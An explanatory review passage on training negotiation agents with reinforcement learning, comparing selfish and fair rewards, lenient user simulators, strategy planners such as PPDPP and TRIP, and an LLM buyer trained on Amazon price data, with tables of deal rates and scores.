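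He and colleagues also ran the experiment on Facebook's game and found a steeper fall in deals with people than Lewis and colleagues had. Training on utility cut the word-by-word agent's deal rate with people from 70% to 33% and its score from 4.7 to 2.9. They left out the extra imitation updates, which may have kept the original agent closer to human behaviour.

The deal rate depends on which reward the agent is trained on. On Facebook's game, the two fairness agents reached deals 79% and 77% of the time, against 78% for people. On Craigslist they closed far more deals than the utility agents, but they weren't especially fair. The act-based fairness agent had learned to reach the midpoint with a simulator, but with people it gave away too much, averaging a utility of −0.28. The imitation-only version was close to even at 0.06.

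The length agents prolonged conversations in different ways. The word-by-word agent repeated stock phrases and then gave in on price, which explains both its 85% deal rate and its poor ratings. The act-based agent asked more questions and delayed making a formal offer. In one dialogue, it asked three times to buy a $60 fitness tracker for $36 while the seller came down to $50, then made a formal offer of $36.

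He et al. trace the utility agent's failure to the simulator. The simulated partner, which imitates people, often agrees after the agent insists for a few turns, but real people get annoyed with a partner who won't compromise. If negotiations with the simulator seldom fail, the agent seldom receives the −1 for failure and learns little from it.

They tried to fix this with a rule that made the agent name a price halfway between the two current offers whenever it made a counter-offer. A learned model still chose the type of act. This agent reached a deal in 75% of its Craigslist negotiations, with an average utility of 0.23 in those deals, and its human-likeness rating of 3.6 was the highest of any agent on the task. If each failure counts as −1, its average reward comes to about −0.08, slightly better than imitation alone.

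Large language models have since removed much of the need for a separate wording component. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers that learn strategy inside the language model, without dialogue acts or human dialogues to imitate. At the standard learning rate, their smallest seller still showed a mild form of the 2017 pattern. Its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9% and its utility per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496, leaving its overall score almost unchanged.

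## Testing selfish and fair agents on people

When their agents lost deals with people, He and colleagues blamed the simulator but left it unchanged, and instead added a rule for the agent's counter-offers. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), at the University of Southern California, changed the simulator in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*. They returned to Facebook's game of books, hats and balls, trained an agent for each combination of two rewards and three practice partners, and tested all six on people.

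### A simulator that seldom refuses

They first trace the problem to the training data. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a model that imitates them learns to agree to almost any terms.

In one example, the players divide two books, a hat and three balls. The hat is worth 7 points to the simulator, each ball 1 point, and the books nothing. The simulator first offers the agent the balls and one book, which would give each side 7 points. The agent replies that it will take the balls and the hat. The simulator accepts and is left with the two books and a score of 0 out of 10, while the agent scores 8. Compared with the simulator's first offer, the agent gained 1 point and the simulator lost 7. A person would have had no reason to accept, since they would also score 0 by walking away.

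Two copies of the trained agent do badly when they negotiate with each other. In another example, one copy could have taken both hats and the other both balls, for 6 points each, with only a 2-point book left to negotiate over. Instead, they repeated their demands until the turns ran out. Over 388 dialogues between two copies, each copy averaged 1.07 points. The average in completed deals was 6.23, which implies that they reached a deal only about 17% of the time.

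Simulators built on large language models have the same fault. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often abandon a contested position after little resistance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in a customer-service test. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to change course quietly after an agent's mistake instead of pushing back, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Bargaining agents also need practice with counterparts who walk away, but simulated users are less likely than people to leave a conversation, according to earlier work cited in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026).

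One remedy is to train the simulator on messages people wrote. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tried this for general-purpose assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, with 283 participants as judges. An assistant trained against a role-playing language model won 51% of comparisons with its untrained version, and one trained against a simulator fine-tuned on human messages won 58%. But the 2017 negotiation simulator also imitated people and was still too lenient.

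### Changing the reward or the partner

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to make the agent care about the other side's result, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes:

reward = x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

Here x is the agent's points and y is the partner's. The coefficient a is the penalty for each point the agent falls behind the partner, and b is the penalty for each point it gets ahead. The selfish agents have a = b = 0, so only their own points count. The fair agents have a = b = 0.75.

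In the example with the hat, the selfish reward is 8 for the lopsided deal and 7 for the equal one. The fair reward is 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2 for the lopsided deal and still 7 for the equal one. The fair reward favors equality so strongly that an agent who is ahead gains 0.75 from another point for its partner but only 0.25 from another point for itself. The formula also penalizes deals that favor the partner. A deal worth 3 points to the agent and 8 to its partner has a reward of −0.75, so the agent would do better to walk away with zero.

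The other remedy keeps the selfish reward but makes the practice partner less willing to concede. The researchers froze the selfish agent they had just trained against the imitator and had a new agent negotiate with it. Both sides got zero if a dialogue reached 20 messages without a deal, so a new agent that never conceded would repeatedly score zero.

The six agents covered every combination of the two rewards and three training partners (the imitator, a fair agent and a selfish agent). All six started from the same imitation model, and each practised in about 16,000 dialogues, roughly four times as many as in 2017. The agent trained with the selfish reward and the imitator as its partner follows the 2017 method and is called the standard selfish agent below.

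Each agent then had 90 to 103 conversations with people recruited through the research platform Prolific, 583 in total. Nobody took part twice. Participants got $2 for about ten minutes, and 15 of them won $10 in a lottery that gave better odds to those who scored well and made an effort.

In nearly 30% of cases, the person and the agent entered final divisions that didn't match. The researchers attributed this mainly to mistakes in entering the deal, so they worked out the agreed division by hand or, in a few unclear cases, discarded the dialogue. Lewis and colleagues had scored every mismatch as a failure, so the standard selfish agent's higher deal rate, 80% against 67% for its 2017 predecessor, doesn't show that people had become more accepting.

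### Walkaways and points with people

Overall points are the expected benefit, and joint points add the agent's to the person's.

| Reward | Training partner | Walkaways | Agent's points per deal | Agent's points overall | Person's points overall | Joint points overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.2% | 6.32 | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.0% | 6.43 | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 |
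| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.2% | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 |
| Selfish | Imitator | 19.8% | 6.96 | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 24.4% | 6.88 | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 9.7% | 6.54 | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 |

The standard selfish agent got the best deals for itself, but one negotiation in five ended in a walkaway. Training against a selfish partner halved the walkaways but reduced the agent's score by 0.42 points per deal. The agent's overall score still rose from 5.58 to 5.90, and the average score of the people it faced rose more, from 4.70 to 6.18.

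The differences in the agents' own overall points were not statistically significant, so the rise from 5.58 to 5.90 could easily be chance. The differences in people's points and in walkaways were significant. The training partner affected walkaways only among the selfish agents, which lost 19, 22 and 10 negotiations to walkaways, in the order of the table, while the fair agents lost 5, 6 and 5. These counts are small, and the difference between 10 walkaways in 103 dialogues and 19 in 96 is borderline significant by itself.

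Grouping the agents by reward shows the trade-off most clearly. In completed deals, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and the fair ones 6.28, a significant difference. But the selfish agents failed to reach a deal in about 18% of their negotiations, compared with 5% for the fair ones, so across all negotiations they averaged about 5.6 points and the fair agents 5.9. At 6.79 points per deal, the selfish agents would have needed to reach a deal in nearly 88% of their negotiations to match the fair agents' overall average, but they did so in only 82%.

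Frequent rejections do less harm in some games. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) studied a trading game with people, language models and agents that reasoned by Bayesian probability. It found that the Bayesian agents captured the most surplus even though others often turned down their trades. Traders in that game could keep their chips for better opportunities later, which isn't possible in Deal or No Deal.

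Some of the deals were lost because the agent bargained badly. In one dialogue, a person offered a selfish agent a book worth 8 points to it. The agent kept asking for the hat as well, which was worth another 2, and the person left. In another, the standard selfish agent wanted all the hats and books, and the person wanted both books. The agent could have taken the hats and one book for 7 points and left the person with 8. Instead it asked for the books and the balls, which would have given it fewer points, since the balls were worth nothing to it, and left the person with zero. The person refused and then walked away.

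The selfish agent that practised on a fair partner had the most walkaways. In simulation, it averaged 8.36 points against that partner, so it had little reason to learn to concede. (With so few dialogues, its difference from the standard selfish agent may be chance.)

By contrast, the agent that practiced against a selfish agent closed about 81% of its negotiations with that partner, an estimate based on the average scores in simulation. The partner had reached a deal with its own copy only 17% of the time. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the new agent learned to give in to avoid scoring zero. Its partner was probably tougher than most people, though, because people reached a deal with the standard selfish agent far more often than the agent's own copy did. The results look much like those in the earlier worked example, in which simulated sellers were too tough.

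The researchers also credit the agent with finding creative deals. In their example, a person cared only about the single book, which was worth 10 points. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, then settled for the ball and two of the three hats. The person scored 10 and the agent 7. The agent could have scored one more point by taking the third hat, which was worth nothing to the person. But people's average scores support the broader claim. They earned 6.85 points per deal with this agent and 5.86 with the standard selfish one. Fewer walkaways can't explain that difference, because the averages cover only completed deals.

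### Satisfaction and liking

After the negotiation, participants rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent, each from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Three fair agents | 4.23–4.33 | 3.79–3.87 |
| Selfish, trained on the imitator | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| Selfish, trained on a fair agent | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Selfish, trained on a selfish agent | 3.96 | 3.50 |

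People were significantly more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more. Chawla and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to people scoring more points with fair agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because people scored more with the selfish agent trained on a selfish partner than with any fair agent, but were less satisfied with it and liked it less.

Haggling may also have lowered this agent's ratings. Its conversations averaged 6.3 messages, compared with 4.4 to 4.9 for the fair agents and 8.7 for the standard selfish one. People who have to refuse two bad offers before getting a good one may enjoy the result less, and the few extra walkaways would also lower the ratings. A shop or an employer that expects to deal with the same people again might care more about these ratings than about an extra fraction of a point.

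### Selfish and prosocial contract negotiators in 2018

Five years earlier, in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) had varied agents' rewards and training partners in similar ways, but their agents did not use natural language. Two parties had to agree which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause had a positive or negative value for each side, known only to that side, and an offer was a string of six ones and zeros. A neural network decided how many clauses to change in the other side's last offer, and a fixed rule picked the changes that helped the agent most.

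The selfish agents' reward was their own points as a fraction of the maximum. Prosocial agents got their points only if both sides scored above zero and no other contract could have helped one side without hurting the other; otherwise they got −0.5. Both kinds of agent also got −0.5 if 30 offers passed without agreement.

The researchers had 38 colleagues play three rounds against each agent:

| Agent | Training partner | Deal rate | Agent's score | Person's score |
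|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 93% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 74% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

As in the later study, selfishness did little to raise the agents' own scores and considerably lowered the scores of the people they faced. Participants earned a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, so they had an extra reason to refuse a deal that gave them the lower score.

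The training partner had a different effect, however. A selfish agent trained against another selfish agent closed hardly more deals with people than one trained against a prosocial agent. When these two selfish agents played each other, the one trained against a selfish partner did slightly better, and Sunder and colleagues concluded that it was the more selfish of the two. The likely reason is that both sides were learning at once. Sunder and colleagues observed that when two selfish agents trained together, one ended up conceding so that the pair could reach deals, and they kept the higher-scoring one for their tests between agents. Chawla and colleagues froze the selfish partner, so only the new agent could learn to concede. Training against a selfish partner seems to teach an agent to compromise only if the partner doesn't learn to concede instead.

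Sunder and colleagues also trained an agent to choose among the four behaviours during a negotiation. It learned to start selfishly and become more generous later. With people, it reached a deal in 88% of negotiations and scored 0.57. It avoided most of the selfish agents' walkaways but didn't score higher than they did.

### How far "be selfish, but wisely" holds

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the selfish agent with the selfish partner outperformed the other variants, and compare the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people pursuing their own interests benefit others. The comparison with the standard selfish agent supports their conclusion, but the comparison with the fair agents gives it much weaker support. Two of the three fair agents scored slightly more for themselves than it did (5.99 and 6.04, against 5.90), and its lead in joint points over the best fair agent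 (12.09 to 11.91) is well within the margin of error. These results give a developer who cares only about the agent's own points no reason to choose the selfish reward.

The game also makes mutual benefit unusually easy to find, because the two players value the items differently. When haggling is only over price, practice with a stubborn seller could still teach a buyer to avoid walkaways, but there would be no items to divide in a way that suits both.

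The agents were small recurrent networks. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025), which shares a university and two researchers with the 2023 study, gives some idea of how the selfish reward works with a stronger model, the pretrained language model Flan-T5. In a game about dividing food, water and firewood between two campers, the Flan-T5 agent reached a deal every time with a partner played by a large language model, but only split the points about evenly, 18.86 to 19.06. The group's own agent, which chose its offers using a prompted language model and an optimiser, walked away 16% of the time and still averaged more, at 21.22. When the partner was instructed to be greedy, the group's agent walked away 85% of the time and averaged 7.9. None of the agents in *ASTRA* negotiated with people.

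Hua and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on the books-hats-balls game with a selfish reward, based on the model's own result. Its average score against simulated opponents rose from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.665 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. But the 2017 agents had already shown that we can't tell from such scores what people would accept.

All the participants in the 2023 study were American native English speakers, and Chawla and colleagues note that negotiating habits differ between cultures. A questionnaire separated people who tend to look after others from those who put themselves first, and the agents did about equally well with both. Each person met an agent only once, so reputation could not affect the results. Norms may also change as people get used to negotiating with machines. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in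 Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that people took less than they could even in anonymous, one-off negotiations, but leaves open whether they would do the same with software.

Chawla and colleagues thought that a purely selfish agent would do best if it trained with many kinds of partner and learned when to press and when to concede. When they tried this, training became unstable because the partner kept changing. They suggest that the dialogues may be too short for an agent to work out whom it is facing, since the human dialogues average 6.6 turns. Later dialogue planners do train on populations of simulated personalities, but they learn to choose among ready-made strategies, not to produce each word.

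## Planners that choose a strategy for each turn

The 2018 agent built by He and colleagues had one component to choose a dialogue act and another to word it. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, applied this division to large language models. Retraining a whole language model for each application was expensive, and developers of commercial models gave outsiders no access to the weights. The researchers therefore left the language model unchanged and trained a small planner, PPDPP, to choose its next move.

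The planner is RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-3.5, and it is the only model that training changes. It reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each of 11 bargaining strategies, such as asking a question, proposing a counter-price or disagreeing with a proposal. Each strategy has a fixed one-line instruction. Software adds the chosen instruction to the prompt of GPT-3.5, which writes the buyer's message. A second copy of GPT-3.5 plays the seller, and a third judges whether the two have reached a deal and at what price.

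In one example, a seller lists a used mattress at $150 and the buyer's target is $135. The planner first picks "use comparatives", which tells GPT-3.5 to suggest a vague price relative to the current one. GPT-3.5 writes that the buyer can't afford that much and asks for a lower price, and the seller comes down to $145. The planner then picks "disagree with a proposal" three times. Each time GPT-3.5 writes that the buyer can pay only $135, and the seller drops to $140 and eventually to $137.50. The planner finally picks "agree with the proposal", and the deal closes.

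None of the 11 instructions contains a price, so how hard the buyer bargained depended on GPT-3.5. When Deng and colleagues replaced it with Vicuna or LLaMA-2, two open models, the buyer gained more but closed fewer deals. They suggest that GPT-3.5 compromises more readily.

### The reward and the update

After each turn, the program queries the judge ten times on whether the parties have reached a deal, and the conversation ends in a deal only if all ten answers are yes. The reward for a deal is the sale-to-list ratio. For the mattress, that is the buyer's saving of $12.50 divided by the $15 gap between list price and target, or 0.83. Each turn that doesn't end the conversation earns −0.1, and the buyer has at most eight turns.

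The training algorithm credits each choice with the total reward from that turn onwards, Rₜ. If we ignore a discount of 0.1% per turn, the final "agree" gets 0.83 and the opening request gets 0.83 − 0.4 = 0.43. The algorithm then uses REINFORCE to update the planner, weighting the update for each choice of strategy by Rₜ without subtracting an average of past rewards. The planner chooses one of 11 strategies per turn, whereas an agent that writes its own messages makes hundreds of choices from a whole vocabulary. That may be why 1,000 practice conversations were enough.

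The penalty of 0.1 per turn is equivalent to $1.50 on this mattress. Accepting $140 at the third turn would have given a reward of 0.67 − 0.2 = 0.47, slightly more than the 0.43 for waiting two more turns to get $137.50. Training therefore favours accepting somewhat earlier than the test does, because the test score ignores the number of turns.

### More benefit, fewer deals

Deng and colleagues also trained PPDPP to give emotional support and to tutor students, where success means solving the patient's problem or getting a correct answer from the student. For bargaining, they measured success by the sale-to-list ratio rather than by whether a deal was reached, because a buyer can nearly always get a deal by paying the list price, which gives a ratio of zero. They also scored a failed negotiation as zero, and reported the deal rate separately.

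With that scoring, dividing the average ratio by the deal rate gives the average ratio in completed deals. The last column below is calculated this way, and the other figures are the paper's results for 188 negotiations with the simulated seller.

| Buyer | Deal rate | Sale-to-list ratio, all negotiations | Sale-to-list ratio per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a planner | 38.3% | 0.159 | 0.41 |
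| PPDPP, imitation only | 66.5% | 0.228 | 0.34 |
| PPDPP, reinforcement learning only | 62.2% | 0.335 | 0.54 |
| PPDPP, imitation then reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 0.338 | 0.55 |

Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the buyer's benefit by 48% and cut its deals from 125 to 115. Deng and colleagues call the lost deals inevitable, because a buyer that maximises its own benefit makes the seller less willing to agree. That seems too strong, since the fully trained planner closed far more deals than GPT-3.5 alone and also got better prices in them. The difference of ten deals in 188 negotiations could also be chance, though the rise in benefit is harder to explain by chance.

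Imitation taught the planner to close deals on poor terms, but after reinforcement learning it performed almost the same as a planner that had skipped imitation.

These results all come from one simulated seller. The paper's human evaluators compared PPDPP's responses with those of other systems and mostly preferred PPDPP's, but they didn't bargain with it.

### Forty practice sellers instead of one

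PPDPP was trained against a seller with no particular personality. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested it on 300 sellers with different personalities. They combined each of five personality traits, such as openness and neuroticism, with each of four decision-making styles, and had GPT-4 write character sketches for the 20 combinations. The sellers' prompts also listed ways to resist, including stalling, questioning the buyer's claims and appealing for sympathy, because language models seldom resist unless told to.

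On average, PPDPP still did better than GPT-3.5 without a planner. It closed 58% of deals, 14 percentage points more, and its sale-to-list ratio was 0.31, up by 0.09. But the gains depended heavily on the seller. With sellers who had a "behavioral" decision-making style, the planner raised the deal rate by 25 points to 78%. With neurotic sellers, it lowered the deal rate by 2 points to 31% and the ratio by 0.02. With "directive" sellers, it raised the deal rate by 5 points but got worse terms overall, lowering the ratio by 0.03. Across all personalities and measures, including those for a second task of persuading people to donate to charity, the planner made little difference in about 18% of comparisons and made results worse in about 9%.

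The researchers' own planner, TRIP, differs from PPDPP in two ways. It trains against 40 simulated sellers, drawn at random for each conversation. Before each choice, GPT-3.5 also processes the conversation and notes the seller's apparent goal, such as a target price, and likely next move. The planner, a small BERT model, takes these notes as input along with the conversation. The reward is the sale-to-list ratio for a deal and −1 for a failure, with the same −0.1 per turn.

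Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with only one of the two changes. The last column is again a calculation from their figures.

| Buyer | Deal rate | Sale-to-list ratio, all negotiations | Sale-to-list ratio per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a planner | 44.4% | 0.222 | 0.50 |
| PPDPP | 58.6% | 0.314 | 0.54 |
| Inference of aims, one practice seller | 57.7% | 0.351 | 0.61 |
| 40 practice sellers, no inference | 69.9% | 0.388 | 0.56 |
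| TRIP (both) | 68.9% | 0.410 | 0.59 |

Practising on 40 sellers raised the deal rate by about 11 points, whether or not the buyer inferred the seller's aims, and hardly changed the terms of each deal. Inferring those aims improved the terms but barely changed the deal rate, which fell from 69.9% to 68.9%. The researchers suggest it fell because the buyer was concentrating on its own benefit, but so small a difference doesn't need an explanation. The pattern did not hold in a version with ten kinds of practice seller, where inference raised the deal rate by three points and did not improve the ratio.

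Chawla and colleagues had found that training with many partners was unstable, but in the TRIP experiments it was unstable only at the start. A planner that practised on many sellers learned more slowly for the first 400 conversations than PPDPP, which practised on a single seller, but overtook it after about 500. PPDPP began to get worse at bargaining after about 600 conversations.

However, the 300 test sellers came from the same 20 combinations and the same kind of prompt as the practice sellers. To check realism, the researchers had annotators compare single replies from the simulated users with replies from ten real people. The annotators judged the simulated replies more natural in 45% of comparisons and the human replies more natural in 18%. But a seller can sound natural and still give way too easily, which these ratings don't measure. The prompt also lets the seller change its target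 price freely and sets no price below which it must refuse.

TRIP was tested with people, which PPDPP had not been in its original paper. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers talked to TRIP, PPDPP and plain GPT-3.5 about prices and charity, producing 50 dialogues for each agent. TRIP did best on both tasks. In bargaining, PPDPP closed more deals than plain GPT-3.5 but took more turns. With this sample size, two deal rates near 50% would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

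### What a penalty for failure does

Scoring a failed negotiation as −1 instead of zero changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose the mattress seller has come down to $145. Accepting gives the buyer a ratio of 0.33. Holding out for $137.50 could raise the ratio to 0.83, but the seller may walk away.

If the seller gives way 60% of the time and failure counts as zero, holding out earns 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.50 on average, so it beats accepting. If failure counts as −1, holding out earns 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and accepting is better. In general, holding out for a ratio h instead of accepting s pays only if the chance of success is above:

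- s / h, when failure scores zero
- (s + 1) / (h + 1), when failure scores −1

For the mattress, these thresholds are 40% and 73%. When the chance is between them, the penalty makes the buyer accept a price it would do better on average to refuse. At 60%, holding out saves an average of $7.50 and accepting saves $5, so the penalty costs the buyer an average of $2.50 per negotiation.

The −1 for failing to reach a deal has the same effect as a bonus of 1 for every deal. On the mattress, that bonus is worth $15, the full difference between the list price and the target. A buyer that pays the list price scores zero, which is better than walking away. Leaving aside the charge per turn, even paying $160, more than the seller asked for, would score better than walking away. He and colleagues' failure score of −1 was milder because deals could also score as low as −1.

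The penalty can help if practice sellers give way more often than real ones, say 70% of the time rather than 35%. A buyer trained with a reward of zero for failure then learns to hold out, and averages 0.29 with real sellers. A buyer trained with the penalty learns to accept $145 and averages 0.33.

A penalty for failed bargains can't help if the practice partners almost never refuse, as with He and colleagues' utility agents. TRIP's high deal rate doesn't show that the penalty worked, because the version that practised on one seller closed no more deals than PPDPP. The deal rate improved when TRIP practised on the 40 sellers. PPDPP may also have been trained with a penalty. Its paper sets the test score for a failed bargain at zero, but its general rule for final rewards would give a failed bargain the judge's −1.

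### Planners from 2024 to 2026

PPDPP and TRIP date from the GPT-3.5 period. Reported scores are much higher for later planners, several of which search through possible continuations before each message. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists many of these results together. The table below adds a buyer from *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, whose planner is called DiffTOD.

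| Planner | Deal rate | Sale-to-list ratio, all negotiations | Sale-to-list ratio per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPDP (2024), trained planner | 74.5% | 0.411 | 0.55 |
| DPDP, search | 97.3% | 0.273 | 0.28 |
| DialogXpert (2025), no reinforcement learning | 87.5% | 0.295 | 0.34 |
| DialogXpert, reinforcement learning | 97.5% | 0.439 | 0.45 |
| DiffTOD (2025) | 87.2% | 0.565 | 0.65 |
| NRPA-GD (2025) | 100% | 0.642 | 0.64 |
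| UP-NRPA (2026), Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 0.687 | 0.69 |
| UP-NRPA, GPT-4o mini | 97.9% | 0.907 | 0.93 |

The planners were tested against different simulated sellers, and the language models behind them also differ, so only comparisons within one system mean much. DPDP has the opposite trade-off from PPDPP. Search led to a deal in nearly every negotiation, but it halved the benefit per deal and left the buyer worse off overall. In DialogXpert, a frozen language model proposes a few strategies and a small trained network chooses among them. Reinforcement learning raised both its deal rate and its benefit with each of the three language models tested.

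DiffTOD plans with a diffusion model, which drafts a whole conversation and fills in the gaps instead of writing from beginning to end. The model learns from human dialogues, and a search then looks for the strategy with the best predicted result. With a different reward in the search, the same model can act as a seller. In that role it closed 72.9% of deals, with a seller-side ratio of 0.361.

The DiffTOD paper also shows how a comparison can hide the trade-off. It reports a deal rate of 0.665 and a ratio of 0.338 for PPDPP as a buyer. The deal rate matches the original PPDPP paper's result for imitation only, while the ratio matches its result after reinforcement learning. No version of PPDPP in the original paper achieved both. Five volunteers compared 50 of DiffTOD's conversations with PPDPP's and preferred DiffTOD's 87% of the time, but they too only read the conversations and did not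 bargain with the systems.

UP-NRPA needs no training in advance. Before each message, it simulates complete conversations with a seller who has a TRIP-style personality, keeps the sequence of strategies that scored best, and makes those strategies more likely in the next round of simulations. With GPT-4o mini, it averaged a ratio of 0.93 per deal, which would mean buying the $150 mattress for about $136.

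That result probably reflects the seller more than the buyer's skill. UP-NRPA rehearses with a simulated seller built from the same personality description as the one in the test, so it can find out what works on that seller before sending a message. A buyer facing a stranger has no such description. Wang and colleagues describe a reward that depends on whether the conversation succeeds and how long it takes. If a planner can get nearly its full target price without being rewarded for price, the sellers probably concede easily. Three annotators judged UP-NRPA the better negotiator in written dialogues, but no person bargained with it.

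The 11 strategies are still in use. *METRO* (2026) includes a buyer that picks from the same list and can pick several at once. Some work has changed the definition of success. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) counts a negotiation as successful only if the parties agree within eight turns at a price no higher than the seller's target. This excludes deals above the list price, but a buyer that pays the list price still passes.

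Other researchers have gone back to training the language model itself. Yu, Lee and Feng (2026), in *STRETCH the Boundaries*, have one model alternate between setting tasks and solving them. In bargaining, it can set conditions such as the other side's bottom line. The reward for setting a task is highest when the model succeeds at it half the time, because a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail gives GRPO no learning signal. The reward for solving a task comes from a judge that scores whether the parties reached a deal and whether the strategy was consistent, so it isn't based purely on the model's own benefit.

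Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way raised its deal rate from 33% to 79%. The price gap, which is the final price as a fraction of the first price proposed, fell from 0.83 to 0.61; lower is better for the buyer. Both results depended on how difficult the practice was. When the researchers aimed for an 80% success rate during practice, the deal rate was 73% and the price gap 0.71. When they made practice very hard by aiming for 20%, the deal rate was 66% and the price gap was 0.83, no better than the untrained model's. GPT-4o mini plays the seller and helps score the result, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from adapting to that one model.

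## A buyer rewarded only for the surplus it captures

Yu and colleagues use a judge to score each negotiation, but Liu and colleagues, whose work supplied the cologne example, base the reward on the final price and a few rules that a program can check. This is what "verifiable rewards" in their title means. The buyer is a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, trained with GRPO without first imitating human dialogues.

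### Prices from Amazon's history

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) estimates sellers' costs and buyers' budgets from past prices, since shops and customers don't publish these figures. Its dataset, AmazonHistoryPrice, covers 930 popular products in 18 categories, taken from camelcamelcamel, a website that tracks prices on Amazon. A product's highest past price serves as its list price, and its lowest stands in for the seller's cost, on the assumption that Amazon's deepest discount comes close to cost. The buyer's budget is 80% of the list price.

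The lowest price averages 51% of the highest, so a typical surplus is about 29% of the list price. For about 5% of products, the cost is above the budget, so no deal can suit both sides. Liu and colleagues trained on 802 of the products and kept 128 for testing.

The fixed 80% makes the buyer's limit less private than it looks. Both sides see the list price, so a seller that noticed the pattern could work out every budget exactly. The seller in training never learns, so it never notices. The buyer does learn, and it can pick up how far below the list price sellers will usually go. Since the test products follow the same rule, the results don't show how the buyer would do in a market with different margins. (In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues also use these products for one version of their test, but they draw on average prices as well as the two extremes.)

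### The reward and the rules

For a deal at price p, with a buyer's budget b and a seller's cost s, the reward is:

reward = (b − p) / |b − s|

A negotiation without a deal scores 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the message format, it scores −1.

The vertical bars are for products whose cost is above the budget. Without them, the reward for overpaying for such a product would be one negative number divided by another, so the buyer's loss would count as a gain. Here the buyer may not exceed its budget and the seller may not go below its cost, so these products have no valid deals. For every valid deal, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus.

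Paying the full budget scores 0, the same as walking away, so this buyer has no reason to accept a deal at its limit and very little reason to accept one just below it. TRIP's buyer lost a point for every failed negotiation, which gave it a strong reason to accept poor deals.

Each message contains hidden reasoning, a short piece of dialogue and a formal action. For its action, the buyer can make an offer, reject one, accept one or quit. The buyer's prompt sets the goal of spending as little as possible, not just staying within budget.

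The seller is an untrained copy of the same model, prompted to get the highest price it can and keep its cost secret. Without the software's block on sales below cost, the buyer could gain by getting the seller to sell at a loss. Xia and colleagues had found that buyers following a simple schedule of offers took more than 100% of the two sides' combined profit from sellers played by ChatGPT, which means those sellers lost money overall.

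The buyer also benefits from speaking first in each of the six rounds, because in the last round it can make a final offer that the seller must accept or lose the sale. A seller who cared only about money would then take any price above cost. Liu and colleagues don't test a version in which the seller makes the last offer.

### Four phases in 60 updates

Liu and colleagues' buyer sharply lowered its opening offers in the first 12 updates. Over the first few updates, it also almost stopped offering more than its budget, which it had done in about 10% of test negotiations before training. Untrained models have a lot of room to open lower, since the average first offer ranged from 81% to 100% of the budget across the 14 that Xia and colleagues tested as buyers. A buyer that opens at 90% of its budget can save at most 10% of it.

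Between updates 12 and 20, sellers stopped accepting the low offers, conversations grew longer, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point in the run. The reward stopped rising because a few very good deals only made up for the growing number of negotiations that earned zero.

From update 20 to 30, the buyer opened slightly higher and closed more deals. Once most of the aggressive attempts to buy a product were scoring zero, any attempt that ended in a deal at a moderate price scored well relative to its group.

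In the last 30 updates, opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to persuasion, saying the buyer had learned to keep the seller talking and bring the price down over several turns.

At update 15, the buyer made good deals but lost many others. Another 45 updates recovered most of the lost deals and improved the terms further, so many of the earlier losses were due to bad bargaining, at least with this seller. A developer who stopped at update 15 might have concluded that better terms required losing those deals. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make an agent tougher, though. Bergemann and colleagues used a similar method and got the opposite result.

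The buyer also learned to quit instead of exceeding its budget when no deal was possible, which raised its average reward on those products from −0.438 to nearly zero. Where a deal was possible, its average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.826.

### From $56 to $30 for the same cologne

Liu and colleagues show the buyer negotiating for the cologne before and after training. The budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24.

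The untrained buyer opens at $50. The seller refuses and asks for $60. In its private reasoning, the buyer treats $60 as within its $56 budget, then offers $56 and tells the seller this is its maximum. The seller accepts, so the buyer spends its whole budget and captures none of the surplus.

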